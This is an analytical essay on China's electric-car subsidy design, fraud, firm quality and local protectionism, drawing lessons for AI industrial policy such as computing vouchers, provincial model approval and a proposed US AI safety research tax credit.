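Barwick and colleagues built a model of the Chinese car market in which buyers choose among cars, firms set prices, and makers of electric cars also choose battery size and weight. They fitted the model to the data and then simulated 2017 under five subsidy designs, each costing the central government 6.33 billion yuan. One design paid the same amount for every battery-powered car, and another was the actual notched schedule. The other three paid a base sum plus a constant rate per unit of range, battery capacity or weight. The range-based version paid 24,704 yuan plus 70 yuan per kilometre.

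The table gives the results as differences from the flat payment, in millions of yuan for 2017. Welfare here means buyers' gains plus firms' profits, minus the damage from emissions.

| Design (Barwick and colleagues) | Buyers' gain | Added emissions damage | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, in steps (actual) | 226 | 70 | 97 |
| Range, constant rate | 317 | 84 | 232 |
| Weight, constant rate | 680 | 182 | 377 |
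| Battery capacity, constant rate | 643 | 155 | 448 |

Replacing the steps with a constant rate eliminates the bunching. Cars that had been at a cutoff become heavier and get smaller batteries, while cars between cutoffs get larger batteries, because every extra kilometre of range now earns more subsidy. The improvement is worth 135 million yuan a year, which is about 2% of the subsidy budget and much less than the state lost to fraud.

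Changing what the state paid for would have mattered more than smoothing the steps in the subsidy schedule. Paying for range encourages carmakers to build light cars, but buyers preferred bigger ones. Paying for battery capacity instead would not reward cutting weight, and it would send more of the money to expensive models, whose sales were too low because they had the highest markups.

The emissions column gives little support for using range as a proxy for clean transport. All four designs that paid for a feature of the car did more environmental damage than the flat payment, because they shifted sales towards larger cars that use more electricity. Paying for battery capacity still came out best overall because it gave buyers better cars. A government that cared only about clean air would have paid the same for every car, regardless of range. One that also wanted a strong car industry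 might reasonably choose differently, and one of its main reasons would be the effect of subsidies on innovation, which the model does not count.

Chinese officials already had a subsidy schedule without steps for electric trucks. The 2016 document that set the notches for cars set a constant subsidy for trucks of 1,800 yuan per kWh of battery. For 2017 the Chinese government (2016) changed this to 1,500 yuan for each of the first 30 kWh, 1,200 for each of the next 20 and 1,000 beyond that, up to 150,000 yuan per truck. Under both schedules, adding one kWh never raised the subsidy by more than 1,800 yuan. But a constant rate can still be too high. If a city had matched the central rate in 2016, a truck maker would have received 3,600 yuan per kWh, more than the roughly 2,900 yuan that a kWh of car battery cost that year, and could have profited by installing batteries that no driver needed.

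The state later made the formula for cars more complicated. Under the Beijing municipal government's *2020年新能源汽车推广补贴方案及产品技术要求*, a car with 400 km of range could earn 22,500 yuan, but never more than 500 yuan per kWh of battery. A maker therefore needed a 45 kWh battery to collect the full sum and could not get it by stripping down a small car. Officials then multiplied the result by factors for the battery's energy density and the car's efficiency. The efficiency factor gave makers a new but smaller target to chase, because a car that beat the required efficiency by 9% got 80% of the money, while one that beat it by 10% got all of it, a difference of up to 4,500 yuan. The minimum range also rose that year from 250 to 300 km, according to the ICCT (2020).

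### The firms that the subsidy attracted

A generous subsidy also changes who enters the industry. *Subsidizing Industry Growth in a Market with Lemons* (Wang and Xing, 2025) studied 57 firms that made electric cars in China between 2012 and 2018. It classed nine as "lemons", meaning firms whose cars had faults that buyers could not see in the showroom, such as failing motors or a higher risk of fire.

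They identified the nine from customer reviews and complaints. They averaged each firm's scores for qualities such as power and handling on Autohome, China's largest car-review site, and counted a firm as a lemon if it averaged below 4.0. The reviews covered only 35 of the firms, so they also used a national complaints site, where a firm counted as a lemon if it had more than three complaints per 1,000 cars sold. The two methods agreed on all 29 firms that had both kinds of data. This is reassuring because the 4.0 cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. Electric-car scores had one peak near 4.7 and another near 4.0, so the cutoff splits a cluster of mediocre firms.

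Three of the nine firms had been facing bankruptcy before they moved into electric cars. They all sold cheap cars with short ranges and could collect the subsidy without forging anything. A fixed payment covers a larger share of a cheap car's price, and the buyers who respond most to a discount are also the most likely to choose the cheapest model. Lemon firms received 9.25 billion yuan in subsidies, about a sixth of the total.

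Wang and Xing then modelled the industry with and without the subsidy. They conclude that the subsidy induced 57% of the lemon firms' entry and 49% of the other firms', so it favoured lemon firms only modestly. Some of its effect was to make lemon firms enter earlier. In 2015 the model has about five lemon firms with the subsidy and fewer than two without it, but by 2018 it has 7.2 with and 5.5 without.

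Bad electric cars also reduced sales for companies that made good ones. Wang and Xing collected reports of 35 electric-car fires and compared sales in the cities where they happened with sales elsewhere. After a fire, other manufacturers sold 10% fewer electric cars in that city, and the effect lasted at least three months. The damage to the industry's reputation cancelled 10.8% of the subsidy's benefits.

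Wang and Xing estimate that benefits over the whole period were 55.7 billion yuan and spending was 56.7 billion, so the net effect was close to zero. The main reason was the size of the subsidies rather than the lemons. Some buyers paid less than a car cost to make, even after subtracting its environmental benefit from that cost. In the model, cutting every subsidy to 70% of its actual level produces a net gain of about 7 billion yuan.

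Much of the benefit came from cheaper batteries. As sales grew, battery makers gained experience and scale, which lowered their costs. Wang and Xing attribute 27.65 billion yuan of benefit to this effect, without which the programme would look like a loss. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cost of electric-car batteries has fallen by more than 90% in a decade, and studies how much of that came from learning through production. This is also the best defence of the range targets. Firms that chased 150 km and then 300 km bought many batteries, and adding range cost about half as much in 2018 as in 2015.

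### Can stricter conditions keep bad firms out?

Lemon firms' cars tended to have short ranges, so Wang and Xing tested whether tying the subsidy to range would have kept these firms out. They compared a flat payment with one that rose by 10,000 yuan for every 100 km of range. In the model, the range-based payment cuts the number of lemon firms in 2015 from 5.13 to 3.07 and hardly changes the number of other firms. By 2018 there are 7.17 lemon firms instead of 7.26, so the range-based payment delays lemon firms more than it excludes them.

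It would probably have worked less well than that in practice. To keep the calculations manageable, Wang and Xing assume that carmakers do not alter their cars when the schedule changes. Barwick and colleagues show that carmakers altered them quickly, and a lemon firm could have done so as easily as any other. The faults in its cars were mostly in the electronics and basic structure. The batteries came from outside suppliers, and those who supplied lemon firms did not clearly differ from those who supplied the rest. A lemon firm could therefore have passed the range test by buying a bigger battery, without fixing the faults.

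The comparison supports tying the payment to range rather than paying the same amount for every car, at least in an industry's first few years. It gives little support to a steeper version of China's schedule, which in 2016 already rose by 10,000 yuan between 150 and 250 km.

Officials also tried screening firms instead of the range of their cars. Fortune's *China toughens up on producing fewer better electric car makers* (2016) describes licensing rules that they had introduced by 2016 for makers of all-electric cars. An applicant had to show research and development, intellectual property, plans for after-sales support and a trial run of at least 15 cars. These requirements are harder to meet by buying a battery than a range target is, but they also favour established companies.

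The subsidy notice of February 2018, reproduced by Huanqiu (2018), went further and tied the money to accidents on the road. If a quality defect caused one, officials could suspend the model from the subsidy list, suspend the manufacturer's eligibility and reduce the payments for that model. A fire is much closer to what the state wanted to prevent than a short range is. But such a rule acts only after an accident has happened. It would work even less well for AI, because the accidents that worry governments most are rare and might be very large.

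Wang and Xing estimate that if buyers had known exactly which firms were lemons, the gain would have been worth 6.13 billion yuan. That is roughly the most a perfect certification scheme could have achieved, before subtracting the cost of inspections.

### Range was measured, sales were reported

Carmakers treated two conditions of the same subsidy differently. To earn money for range, a firm had to send its car to a government-chosen testing agency, and the industry ministry published the result. Firms responded by changing their cars. But firms submitted their own paperwork to claim money for sales, and some forged it.

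This suggests that a state should prefer a proxy that someone other than the recipient measures. In the earlier payoff comparison, outside measurement raises g, the cost of faking the condition, which may make it cheaper to meet the condition honestly. Firms will still aim at the target, so the state also has to choose a measure that produces something useful when they do. A larger battery gave drivers a more useful car, but cutting 94 kg to gain the same 10 km mostly gave them a smaller one.

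Carmakers had a clear incentive to cheat on range. The average electric model in Barwick and colleagues' data sold about 3,000 cars a year, so one false test result at the 150 km cutoff would have been worth about 60 million yuan a year. If the tests had been easy to corrupt, there would probably have been at least a few scandals about them, as there were over bus sales.

But the comparison has problems. Barwick and colleagues consider manipulation of the range data unlikely because of how the tests were run, but they did not search for it. Forged sales came to light because the finance ministry looked for them. Nobody seems to have investigated the testing agencies as hard, which may partly explain the lack of scandals. The worst frauds also involved buses, where the payments were larger and no private owner registered the vehicle, so some of the difference in behaviour may come from the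 vehicles and the buyers rather than from who did the measuring.

A test also covers only the car that the maker submits. Lifan and Hengtong sold vehicles with smaller batteries than they had declared, and testing a prototype with the declared battery would not have caught them. In 2020 the industry ministry inspected electric vehicles in production and found 27 models from 25 companies that did not consistently match their approved specifications, according to 42HOW's *The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) summoned 25 new energy* (2020). An AI developer can change a model after a test far more easily than a carmaker can change a production line, so outside testers would need to keep checking the version that customers use.

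Even an honest test of the right car may be a poor measure of ordinary driving. Under China's new rules, plug-in hybrids must cover 100 km on battery power alone, up from 43 km. CleanTechnica (2025), reporting on the change, calls the country's current range test "very generous". A hybrid that reaches 100 km in the test may cover noticeably less on a cold motorway, but its maker will still have met the requirement.

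## Why did local governments protect their own carmakers, and would they do the same for AI firms?

Chinese cities and provinces had two conflicting roles in the electric-car subsidies. Their offices registered vehicles and handled much of the paperwork behind subsidy claims, so they were in the best position to notice a false one. But city and provincial governments also wanted their own carmakers to grow, and many practised local protectionism, which means favouring local firms over outside competitors.

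### What a local official gained

In *Local Protectionism, Market Structure, and Social Welfare*, Barwick, Cao and Li (2021) trace the protection of local carmakers to the way China funds its local governments and promotes its officials. After the market reforms of 1978, economic growth became the most important measure in an official's performance review. Local governments also fund most of their spending from local revenue, so they need firms that bring in tax. Some officials gained personally too. Governments appoint the top executives of their state-owned carmakers, people move between government and company jobs, and officials have used the companies to find jobs for relatives.

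In 2016, one false subsidy claim for a large electric bus could cost the central government 500,000 yuan. A city official who exposed the claim would have saved the city only its own top-up, and might have ruined a local employer. City officials therefore had less reason to check claims carefully, which lowers p, the chance of getting caught, in the earlier payoff comparison.

A city has more reason to check subsidy claims when it pays a larger share of the subsidy. In 2024, China's central government weakened that incentive by raising its own share of local trade-in subsidies, which reward people for replacing an old car, from 60% to 90%, according to Rhodium Group's *China’s Subsidies Are Fueling “Involutionary” Competition in the Auto Sector*. A false claim for a 15,000 yuan subsidy used to cost the local government 6,000 yuan and now costs it 1,500.

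### Rebates, licence fees and a five-metre car

A 1993 law forbids local governments to favour local firms, so they tend to do it quietly. Barwick and colleagues still found more than 100 examples by searching online. Some cities required taxi companies to buy local cars. Others waived road tolls for local brands or made it harder for outside brands to open dealerships. In 1999 Shanghai set the minimum price of a licence plate at 20,000 yuan for a locally made car and 98,000 yuan for any other. Hubei province, home of a rival carmaker, retaliated with a 70,000-yuan charge on buyers of Shanghai's Santana.

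From July 2012 to June 2013, the city of Changchun paid residents between 3,500 and 7,000 yuan, about 5% of the price, to buy one of three models made by FAW, a state-owned carmaker based there. Barwick and colleagues compared sales of these models in Changchun with their sales in other cities and with sales of other models in Changchun. They found that the rebate raised sales by 54% to 71%, depending on which cities they used for comparison. Cars from FAW's joint venture with Volkswagen, which did not qualify, sold no better than before. The effect is very large for a 5% discount, but the rebates may have been bigger than the official document stated, since newspapers reported up to 30,000 yuan for one model.

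A government can also write a rule that favours some firms without naming them. In June 2020 Shenzhen, where BYD has its headquarters, offered private buyers up to 40,000 yuan for an electric or plug-in car, a year after the central government had announced an end to local subsidies. One condition was a length of between 4.97 and 5.2 metres. Caixin's *Shenzhen’s New Subsidies Mark Reversal in China’s Green Vehicle Policy* (2020) reported that BYD's flagship model fell within that range, while Tesla's Model 3, at 4.694 metres, was too short. Several other BYD models met every requirement, but Xpeng's G3 and Nio's ES6 failed at least one. A product executive at one carmaker told Caixin that the size limit had no reasonable basis. It is hard to think of an environmental reason to subsidise a five-metre car but not a shorter one, which would usually need less electricity, though this doesn't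 prove that officials wrote the rule for BYD.

Some cities kept their own lists of approved electric models and denied local subsidies to cars that weren't listed, even if they qualified nationally. In 2014 China's cabinet, the State Council, told local governments to stop this, to stop retesting cars that had passed national tests, and to stop demanding that carmakers build local factories or buy local parts.

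### Measuring favouritism at the province border

Measures like these are hard to add up because many leave no public record. Barwick and colleagues therefore looked at sales, using every new car registration in China from 2009 to 2011. State-owned carmakers sold far better at home than elsewhere. Xiali had 2.4% of the national market but about 16% of the market in Tianjin, its home. For the median state-owned firm, market share was 236% higher in the home province than nationally. It was 87% higher for joint ventures between state-owned and foreign firms, and 8% lower for private Chinese firms.

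Local cars might sell better at home because of favouritism, or because they are cheaper to deliver or suit local roads and incomes better. To separate these causes, Barwick and colleagues grouped 630 counties along province borders into 285 clusters of neighbours. Buyers on the two sides of a border have similar incomes and live about as far from the factory, but different provincial governments set their rules. State-owned brands still sold about 2.6 times as many cars on their home side of the border as on the other side, and joint ventures sold about 1.5 times as many. Private firms had a small home advantage, which mostly disappeared when the comparison covered only neighbours with similar GDP per person.

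Differences in taste or loyalty across provincial borders don't seem to explain why cars sell better in their home province. To test for taste, Barwick and colleagues paired each car with a similar one from another province, such as the Honda Civic from Hubei and the Toyota Corolla from Tianjin, and swapped their home provinces in the data. If Hubei's buyers simply liked that type of car, the Corolla should have sold well there too, but the matched cars had no such advantage. Local pride also seems an unlikely cause. In a survey of 297 visitors to car dealers in Chongqing, fewer than a third could correctly identify the two local firms and who owned them, and those who could ranked buying local as the least important factor in their choice. It is also unclear why buyers would feel pride in local state-owned firms but not in local private ones.

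Barwick and colleagues estimated that all the forms of protection together had the same effect as a discount on local cars of 31% for state-owned brands and 18% for joint ventures. They illustrate the harm with a buyer who values car A at 10,000 yuan more than its price and local car B at 6,000 yuan more. A 5,000-yuan subsidy on B makes it the better deal by 1,000 yuan, so the buyer switches. The government has spent 5,000 yuan to make the buyer 1,000 yuan better off, and the other 4,000 yuan is lost.

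Across the country, such switches cost consumers 12.6 billion yuan over the three years. Protected firms also raised their prices, which brought the loss to 21.9 billion yuan. Barwick and colleagues estimate that this was 41% of the total subsidy, which includes the value of all the discounts, not just cash. Firms gained 8.8 billion yuan in profit and governments 4.7 billion in tax, so the net loss was 8.4 billion yuan.

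That figure could be too high, because the method counts any unexplained home advantage as protection. It could also be much too low. If half of the protection was cash subsidies, the harm from the taxes needed to fund them would have more than tripled the net loss, and each extra job in the car industry would have cost more than 3 million yuan.

The data predate China's mass market for electric cars, and the best evidence from that market is weaker. Fu and Wang (2025), in *Local Subsidies, Local Protectionism and Market Concentration*, studied 270 Chinese cities from 2016 to 2019 and found that each additional 10,000 yuan of local subsidy raised the concentration of a city's electric-car market by 8%. They attribute this to protectionist conditions attached to the subsidies, not to the money. Theirs is a short conference paper, and cities that paid generous subsidies probably differed from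 the rest in other ways.

### Why no province stops on its own

A province can gain from protecting its carmakers even when the country as a whole loses. Barwick and colleagues calculated what would happen if each province protected its carmakers while no other did. In Shanghai's case, the province would gain 0.7 billion yuan and the rest of China would lose 2.5 billion, a net loss of 1.8 billion for the country.

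Suppose China consisted of two provinces, A and B, each like Shanghai, and when one protected its carmakers, the other lost the full 2.5 billion yuan. The table shows what each would gain or lose, in billions of yuan.

| | B does not protect | B protects |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not protect** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −2.5, B: +0.7 |
| **A protects** | A: +0.7, B: −2.5 | A: −1.8, B: −1.8 |

Each province is 0.7 billion yuan better off if it protects, whatever the other does. Both therefore protect and lose 1.8 billion each, when they would have lost nothing if neither had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The central government could end it by fining each protecting province more than 0.7 billion yuan, but it would first have to detect the protection, and a province can easily claim that a rule about the length of a car has some other purpose. It is simpler to limit how much a province can offer.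 In 2025 the central government capped local trade-in subsidies at 15,000 yuan for an electric car, which Rhodium Group explains as a way to stop localities from outbidding one another. An earlier rule had limited local electric-car subsidies to half the central subsidy.

In the simulation, protection benefited every province with a local state-owned or joint-venture brand except Anhui. Anhui's state-owned carmakers earned too little on their cheap cars to make up for the cost to buyers, but the province protected them anyway. This suggests that officials care more about the local firm itself, or their own careers, than about the province's overall welfare. If so, they would be even harder to persuade than the table implies.

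### What cities and private carmakers built together

Support from local governments also helped create some of the best electric-car companies in the world. *How Local China Built the EV Boom* (Lu and Ma, 2026) argues that alliances between cities and private firms drove much of the industry's growth, often in spite of central policy. For decades the central government had reserved the most profitable part of the car industry, joint ventures with foreign brands, for a few large state-owned firms. Cities that could not attract one of these firms looked for private partners. In 2024 only three of the ten best-selling brands of electric and plug-in cars belonged to state-owned firms or their joint ventures.

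Hefei, the capital of Anhui, is the best-known success. A new electric-car company needed approval from two central agencies, and by 2019 only 12 of roughly 100 hopeful firms had both. Nio got around the requirement by having JAC, a struggling state-owned carmaker in the region, build its cars under JAC's licence. The practice was controversial, but regulators tolerated it. In 2020, when Nio was short of money, Hefei invested 7 billion yuan in the company, and the stake more than doubled in value within months.

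Rugao, a county in eastern China, put 6.6 billion yuan into a carmaker called Sailin without properly examining its investors or technology, and Sailin made almost no cars. Lu and Ma also blame local investment for chronic overcapacity. They argue that it kept failed firms alive because a firm's collapse would hurt the government that had funded it.

Lu and Ma's case histories show convincingly that cities helped particular firms when central policy would have kept them out. They cannot show how the industry would have developed with fewer central barriers and less provincial favouritism. Both the successes and the frauds happened because local officials were willing to bend national rules for firms they wanted. In Hefei this helped a real carmaker get around a bad rule, while elsewhere it helped firms register buses that did not exist. A central government that removed all local discretion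 would prevent some of the successes as well as the frauds.

The alliances also show that private firms can win local protection. Between 2009 and 2011, BYD had almost no home advantage, with 4.6% of the national market and 4.8% of the market in its home province. By 2020 it was one of Shenzhen's most important companies, and the city was offering a subsidy that suited it. This matters for AI because many of China's leading developers are private.

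### Used cars that nobody had driven

Local governments have also helped carmakers inflate their sales. China has allowed exports of used cars since 2019. A trader buys a new car, registers it with Chinese plates, immediately reclassifies it as second-hand and ships it abroad. The industry calls such a car a "zero-mileage used car". The manufacturer books a domestic sale at once, even if no Chinese customer wanted the car.

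In June 2025 Reuters identified 20 local governments that had described their support for exporting new cars as "used" in public documents (*China auto industry inflates sales by exporting new cars as 'used'*, carried in Pakistan Today). Guangzhou set aside extra licence plates for these exports, although the city limits plates to reduce traffic and pollution. Shenzhen promoted them as part of a plan to export 400,000 vehicles a year. Other places offered free warehouses or faster tax rebates. Two industry executives told Reuters that local governments court the exporters because each car generates two transactions, a purchase and a sale, which quickly raises local GDP figures. Officials may be promoted or demoted depending on whether they meet their growth targets.

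Used-car exports rose from 4,300 in 2020 to 436,000 in 2024. A consultant to the dealers' association estimated that 90% of the 2024 total, or about 392,000 vehicles, had never been driven. Most ran on petrol. The trade is closer to relabelling than to Gemsea's invented buses, because the cars exist and foreigners buy them. Cui Dongshu, the secretary general of the passenger-car association, praised it as a way into markets with trade barriers. But by supplying plates for these cars, governments helped make domestic registrations a misleading measure of demand for Chinese cars.

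The central government wanted growth but objected to reporting it this way. On 10 June 2025 the Communist Party's newspaper condemned domestic sales of zero-mileage cars. In November the commerce ministry ordered exporters to get the manufacturer's confirmation of after-sales service for any car registered less than six months earlier (Luo, 2025, *China Tightens Regulations on Zero-Kilometer Used Car Exports*). The six-month limit is a notch, because the requirement no longer applies once a car passes it. In Shine's *New regulation looks to curb ‘zero-mileage’ used car exports*, one trader suggested storing the cars for more than 180 days, but worried about what that would do to the batteries.

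### What Chinese cities offer AI firms

Chinese cities now compete for AI companies in a similar way, mainly with computing vouchers that pay part of the cost of renting AI chips. At least 17 city governments had promised these vouchers by 2024, according to OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing ‘vouchers’ to its underpowered start-ups*. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes a "provincial race" that also includes subsidies for using AI models and incentives for skilled workers.

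In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers, which cover up to 30% of rental costs, along with 300 million yuan for firms that use other companies' language models and 100 million yuan for training data (Shanghai government, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more*, 2025). A Beijing district pays up to 65% of the cost of model services, but only for firms that operate there (Beijing government, *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers*, 2026). Qingyang, a city in the poor north-western province of Gansu, attracts data centres with cheap electricity. In one Wuhan business park, an entrepreneur who bought a coffee also received 200,000 tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage), worth about a dollar.

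*Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the coffee and the voucher programmes in Wuhan and several other cities, and is sceptical about where the money goes. One Wuhan district requires applicants to have at least 5 million yuan in annual revenue or 20 staff, which excludes most small startups. Some vouchers work only on local computing platforms, and the cost of adapting software to those platforms can cancel out the discount. The commentary also warns that smaller cities are copying the policy without enough demand, and that firms could inflate their use of computing to collect more subsidy, though it cites no proven case of such fraud.

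The fraud would be easy to design. Suppose a firm buys 1 million yuan of model services it doesn't need and the state pays 65%. The firm pays the other 350,000 yuan, which it loses if the seller is unrelated. If the seller is an affiliate, that money stays within the group, and the state's 650,000 yuan is profit, less the cost of running the chips. Some bus makers had sold vehicles to affiliates in much the same way. Counting tokens would not expose the scheme, because a program could generate usage by sending the model meaningless questions.

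Data centres may repeat the overcapacity in cars. Chen (2026), in *Backlash vs boom*, reports a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties have won investments ahead of some major cities, amid worries about overbuilding. The city of Beijing alone aimed to add 50,000 petaflops of AI computing power in the second half of 2026 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), according to Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world's factory*. The official account in People's Daily, *China unfolds AI landscape with diversified local strengths* (2026), describes the AI industry as "locally tailored but nationally coordinated". The central governmentTML described the car industry in similar terms for years, during which more than 100 firms tried to build electric cars.

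### Would a city overlook an unsafe model?

Wasted vouchers cost money but don't make AI more dangerous. The safety risk would come from local officials who check a local company's models. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company generally has to file the model and a safety assessment with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The national office makes the final decision.

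The provincial office has some of the same incentives as the offices that registered buses. A successful AI company brings tax revenue and prestige to its home province, while an accident with its model could hurt people anywhere. Lu and Ma see a similar alliance behind DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund. They write that it "thrived under municipal protection" while some central leaders were criticising hedge funds as speculators. But they don't describe what the city did, and protecting a company from political criticism is different from approving an unsafe model.

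Local governments would find it harder to protect AI firms than carmakers. A city could favour local cars because every buyer had to register with a local office, but people can use a chatbot from any province without registering locally. Local governments can still favour a local model in their own purchasing, or tie vouchers to it, but they have much less influence over private customers. Many vouchers also subsidise firms that use AI, and those firms may choose a model from another province, so these vouchers shut out competitors less than Changchun's rebate did.

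Local officials also face different risks with AI firms. The national regulator cares a great deal about what chatbots say on political subjects, and an official who approved a model that embarrassed the leadership would probably suffer for it. Provincial offices therefore have a strong reason to check for political content, but much less reason to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon, unless the national regulator tests for that too.

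The most important difference is how much there is to inspect. No central agency could have inspected every subsidised bus, but only a few companies in China train models near the highest level of capability. A central agency could test each of their models itself, without relying on officials who answer to the company's home city.

### American states and their AI companies

American states compete for data centres too, and dozens have exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax. Courts read the Commerce Clause of the US constitution as forbidding states to discriminate against one another's goods, and Barwick and colleagues argue that this largely prevents the kind of protection they found in China. Among the 16 carmakers with American assembly plants, only five had a home advantage, which ranged from 30% to 65%. But the clause has not stopped states from bidding for new factories and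 data centres.

Chen contrasts China's scramble to build data centres with a backlash against them in American townships. An American mayor who needs votes from people worried about noise and electricity bills has a reason to refuse a data centre. Voters don't constrain Chinese officials in the same way, and a county chief who needs promotion has a reason to build one.

On AI safety, California has not behaved like Shenzhen. It was the first state to impose a law like SB 53 on frontier developers, even though several of the most important ones, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are based there. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, and SB 53's maximum penalty is tiny compared with the revenue of the companies it covers. California seems willing to regulate its own AI companies as long as the rules don't threaten their business.

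The states' contest for data centres would become a safety problem if they attached safety conditions to their tax breaks. A state that required a demanding audit could lose a data centre to a neighbour that required less, and the neighbour would gain the tax revenue while everyone shared the added risk. The table above shows these payoffs. A federal tax credit would avoid this contest, because a company could not get easier terms by moving to another state.

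## Could companies relabel ordinary AI research to claim a safety tax credit?

A federal tax credit would let companies subtract a share of their safety research spending from their tax bills, so the tax authority would have to decide which research counts as safety research. If the credit were 25%, every dollar that a company booked as safety research would cut its tax bill by 25 cents, whatever the dollar paid for. A company could claim the credit by doing more safety research or by relabelling other work.

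### The two fullest proposals

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began pressing Republicans in Congress to add a safety credit to that year's main budget bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The group's plan, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, would offer a 25% tax credit for research in eight fields: governance, security, safety, fairness, alignment with human values, transparency, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. A company would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish its findings (with redactions for security) and maintain a public policy on how it handles risk. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, which would expire after ten years.

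The eight fields are broad. The last covers research on effective ways for people and AI to interact, which describes much of the ordinary design work behind a chatbot. Requiring a public policy would not screen out many large developers either. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, which explains the plan for the same group, Haykel notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have such policies, and California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish something similar.

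The other proposal comes from two legal scholars. Their draft article, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025), combined a tax credit for safety research with one for people who buy safe AI systems. It also proposed escalating tax penalties for companies that break safety standards, with the proceeds going to public safety research. The published version, *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), keeps both credits and would fund the public research by "recapturing tax benefits from unsafe developers".

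The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed the draft, lists spending that would qualify, including training staff in secure design, alignment research, testing against deliberate attacks and work on making a model's decisions understandable. The state would take credits back if a company's AI later caused a significant safety failure. Because that rule penalises failures rather than false claims, a lab that relabelled $100 million of ordinary research would keep its credits if no such failure occurred. An honest lab could still lose its credits after a failure.

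Arbel writes that the published article also contains rules for audits and for attestation, in which someone vouches for a claim. An automatically generated summary of the draft on Arbel's website mentions detailed safety documents, industry benchmarks and the IRS's experience of judging research claims. The IRS knows how to decide whether work is research, but deciding whether research makes AI safer is a different skill. Narotzki says Eyal and Arbel acknowledge that tax officials may lack this expertise and would need retraining or outside help.

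### What relabelling would earn

Suppose a lab spent $200 million on safety research last year and spends the same this year. Under the advocacy group's plan, it earns nothing because its spending has not grown. Its accountants then relabel $100 million of work on making models more capable as "robustness", and the lab reports $300 million in safety spending. With a 25% credit, the lab would receive $25 million if the credit covered only the increase, or $75 million if it covered all qualifying spending.

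The plan leaves unclear which of these is right, but Haykel's explanation suggests the larger figure. Haykel imagines a company called Matrix with $1 billion of income before tax and $40 million of qualifying research, and takes 25% of the whole $40 million to get $10 million. Haykel then describes the $10 million as income on which Matrix would pay no tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, that exemption would save Matrix only $2.1 million, while a true credit would save it the full $10 million. A law would have to specify whether the $10 million is exempt income or a credit.

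Haykel also says that comparing spending with last year's makes the credit reward new research instead of subsidising existing research. But in the Matrix example, once a company exceeds last year's figure, the state pays 25% of its entire safety budget, including existing research. A lab that reported $200 million last year gets nothing if it reports the same amount this year, and $50 million if it reports one dollar more.

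Reporting more this year also raises the figure the lab has to beat next year. The table shows what a lab could collect over ten years under a true credit, in millions of dollars. In every row, the lab's genuine safety spending starts at $200 million, and it stays there in all but the last.

| What the lab does | Credit on the increase only | Credit on all qualifying spending |
|---|---|---|
| Relabels $100 million every year | 25 | 75 |
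| Relabels $100 million every other year | 125 | 375 |
| Relabels $1 million in the first year and $1 million more each year | 2.5 | 514 |
| Really spends an extra $100 million every year | 25 | 75 |

A lab that relabels the same $100 million every year collects only once, because its reported spending stops growing after the first year. It does better by relabelling in alternate years, which lets the baseline fall back to $200 million. An auditor would probably notice a reported budget that alternated between $200 million and $300 million. If the credit covers all qualifying spending, the lab doesn't need to take that risk, because relabelling another $1 million each year earns more and looks like normal growth.

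The last row is just as bad for the proposal. If the credit covered only the increase in spending, a lab that did an extra $100 million of safety research every year would spend $1 billion over the decade and get back $25 million, or 2.5%. Congress could fix this by measuring every year against the same baseline, such as spending in the year before anyone proposed the credit. The honest lab would then earn $25 million a year, a 25% subsidy. But so would a lab that relabelled $100 million a year, so a fixed baseline would make the credit more useful but no harder to cheat.

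The duty to publish is a better defence. A lab usually wants to keep its most valuable capability research from competitors, and would not reveal it for a credit of 25 cents on the dollar. That should steer relabelling towards work that the lab doesn't mind publishing or can redact on security grounds. Readers also can't tell from a paper on robustness whether the research cost $2 million or $100 million, even if they can judge its quality.

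### How Chinese firms relabelled research

The closest evidence comes from a Chinese tax cut for companies that spend heavily on research and development (R&D). *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. To qualify, small firms had to spend at least 6% of their sales on R&D, medium firms 4% and large firms 3%. Qualifying firms paid 15% tax on their profits instead of the normal 25%.

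Firms clustered just above the thresholds, as carmakers had at the range cutoffs. Small firms clustered only at 6%, medium firms only at 4% and large firms only at 3%, so the tax cut must have been the reason. Large foreign-owned firms, which had their own low tax rates before 2008, began clustering at 3% only after a reform took those rates away. Among firms close enough to the thresholds to respond, the tax cut raised reported R&D in 2011 by about 25% for large firms, 17% for medium ones and 10% for small ones.

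To find out how much of this was real, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounts list R&D under administrative expenses, along with office salaries, business travel and equipment. If a firm relabels travel as research, its R&D rises and its other administrative expenses fall by the same amount. At the threshold, these other expenses dropped by 0.8% of sales among large firms, more than a quarter of the 3% they needed. The drops were 1.4% among small firms and 1.3% among medium firms. Firms showed no such drop at the thresholds that applied to other sizes of firm.

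A firm with sales of 300 million yuan, for example, had to spend 9 million yuan on R&D to qualify. It could spend 6.6 million and relabel 2.4 million of salaries and travel as R&D. With a profit of 30 million yuan, it would then save 3 million yuan in tax without doing any more research.

Chen and colleagues then fitted a model of how firms choose between doing research and relabelling, and estimated that 24.2% of all reported R&D was relabelled. The relabelled share of the increase caused by the tax cut was presumably higher, because firms had little reason to relabel without the tax cut.

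The estimate depends on how one interprets the drop in other expenses. Chen and colleagues point out that some firms may really have moved money from administration to research, and others may have started counting research they had previously overlooked. Neither would be gaming, but firms that were only improving their bookkeeping would have had no reason to do so just at the threshold.

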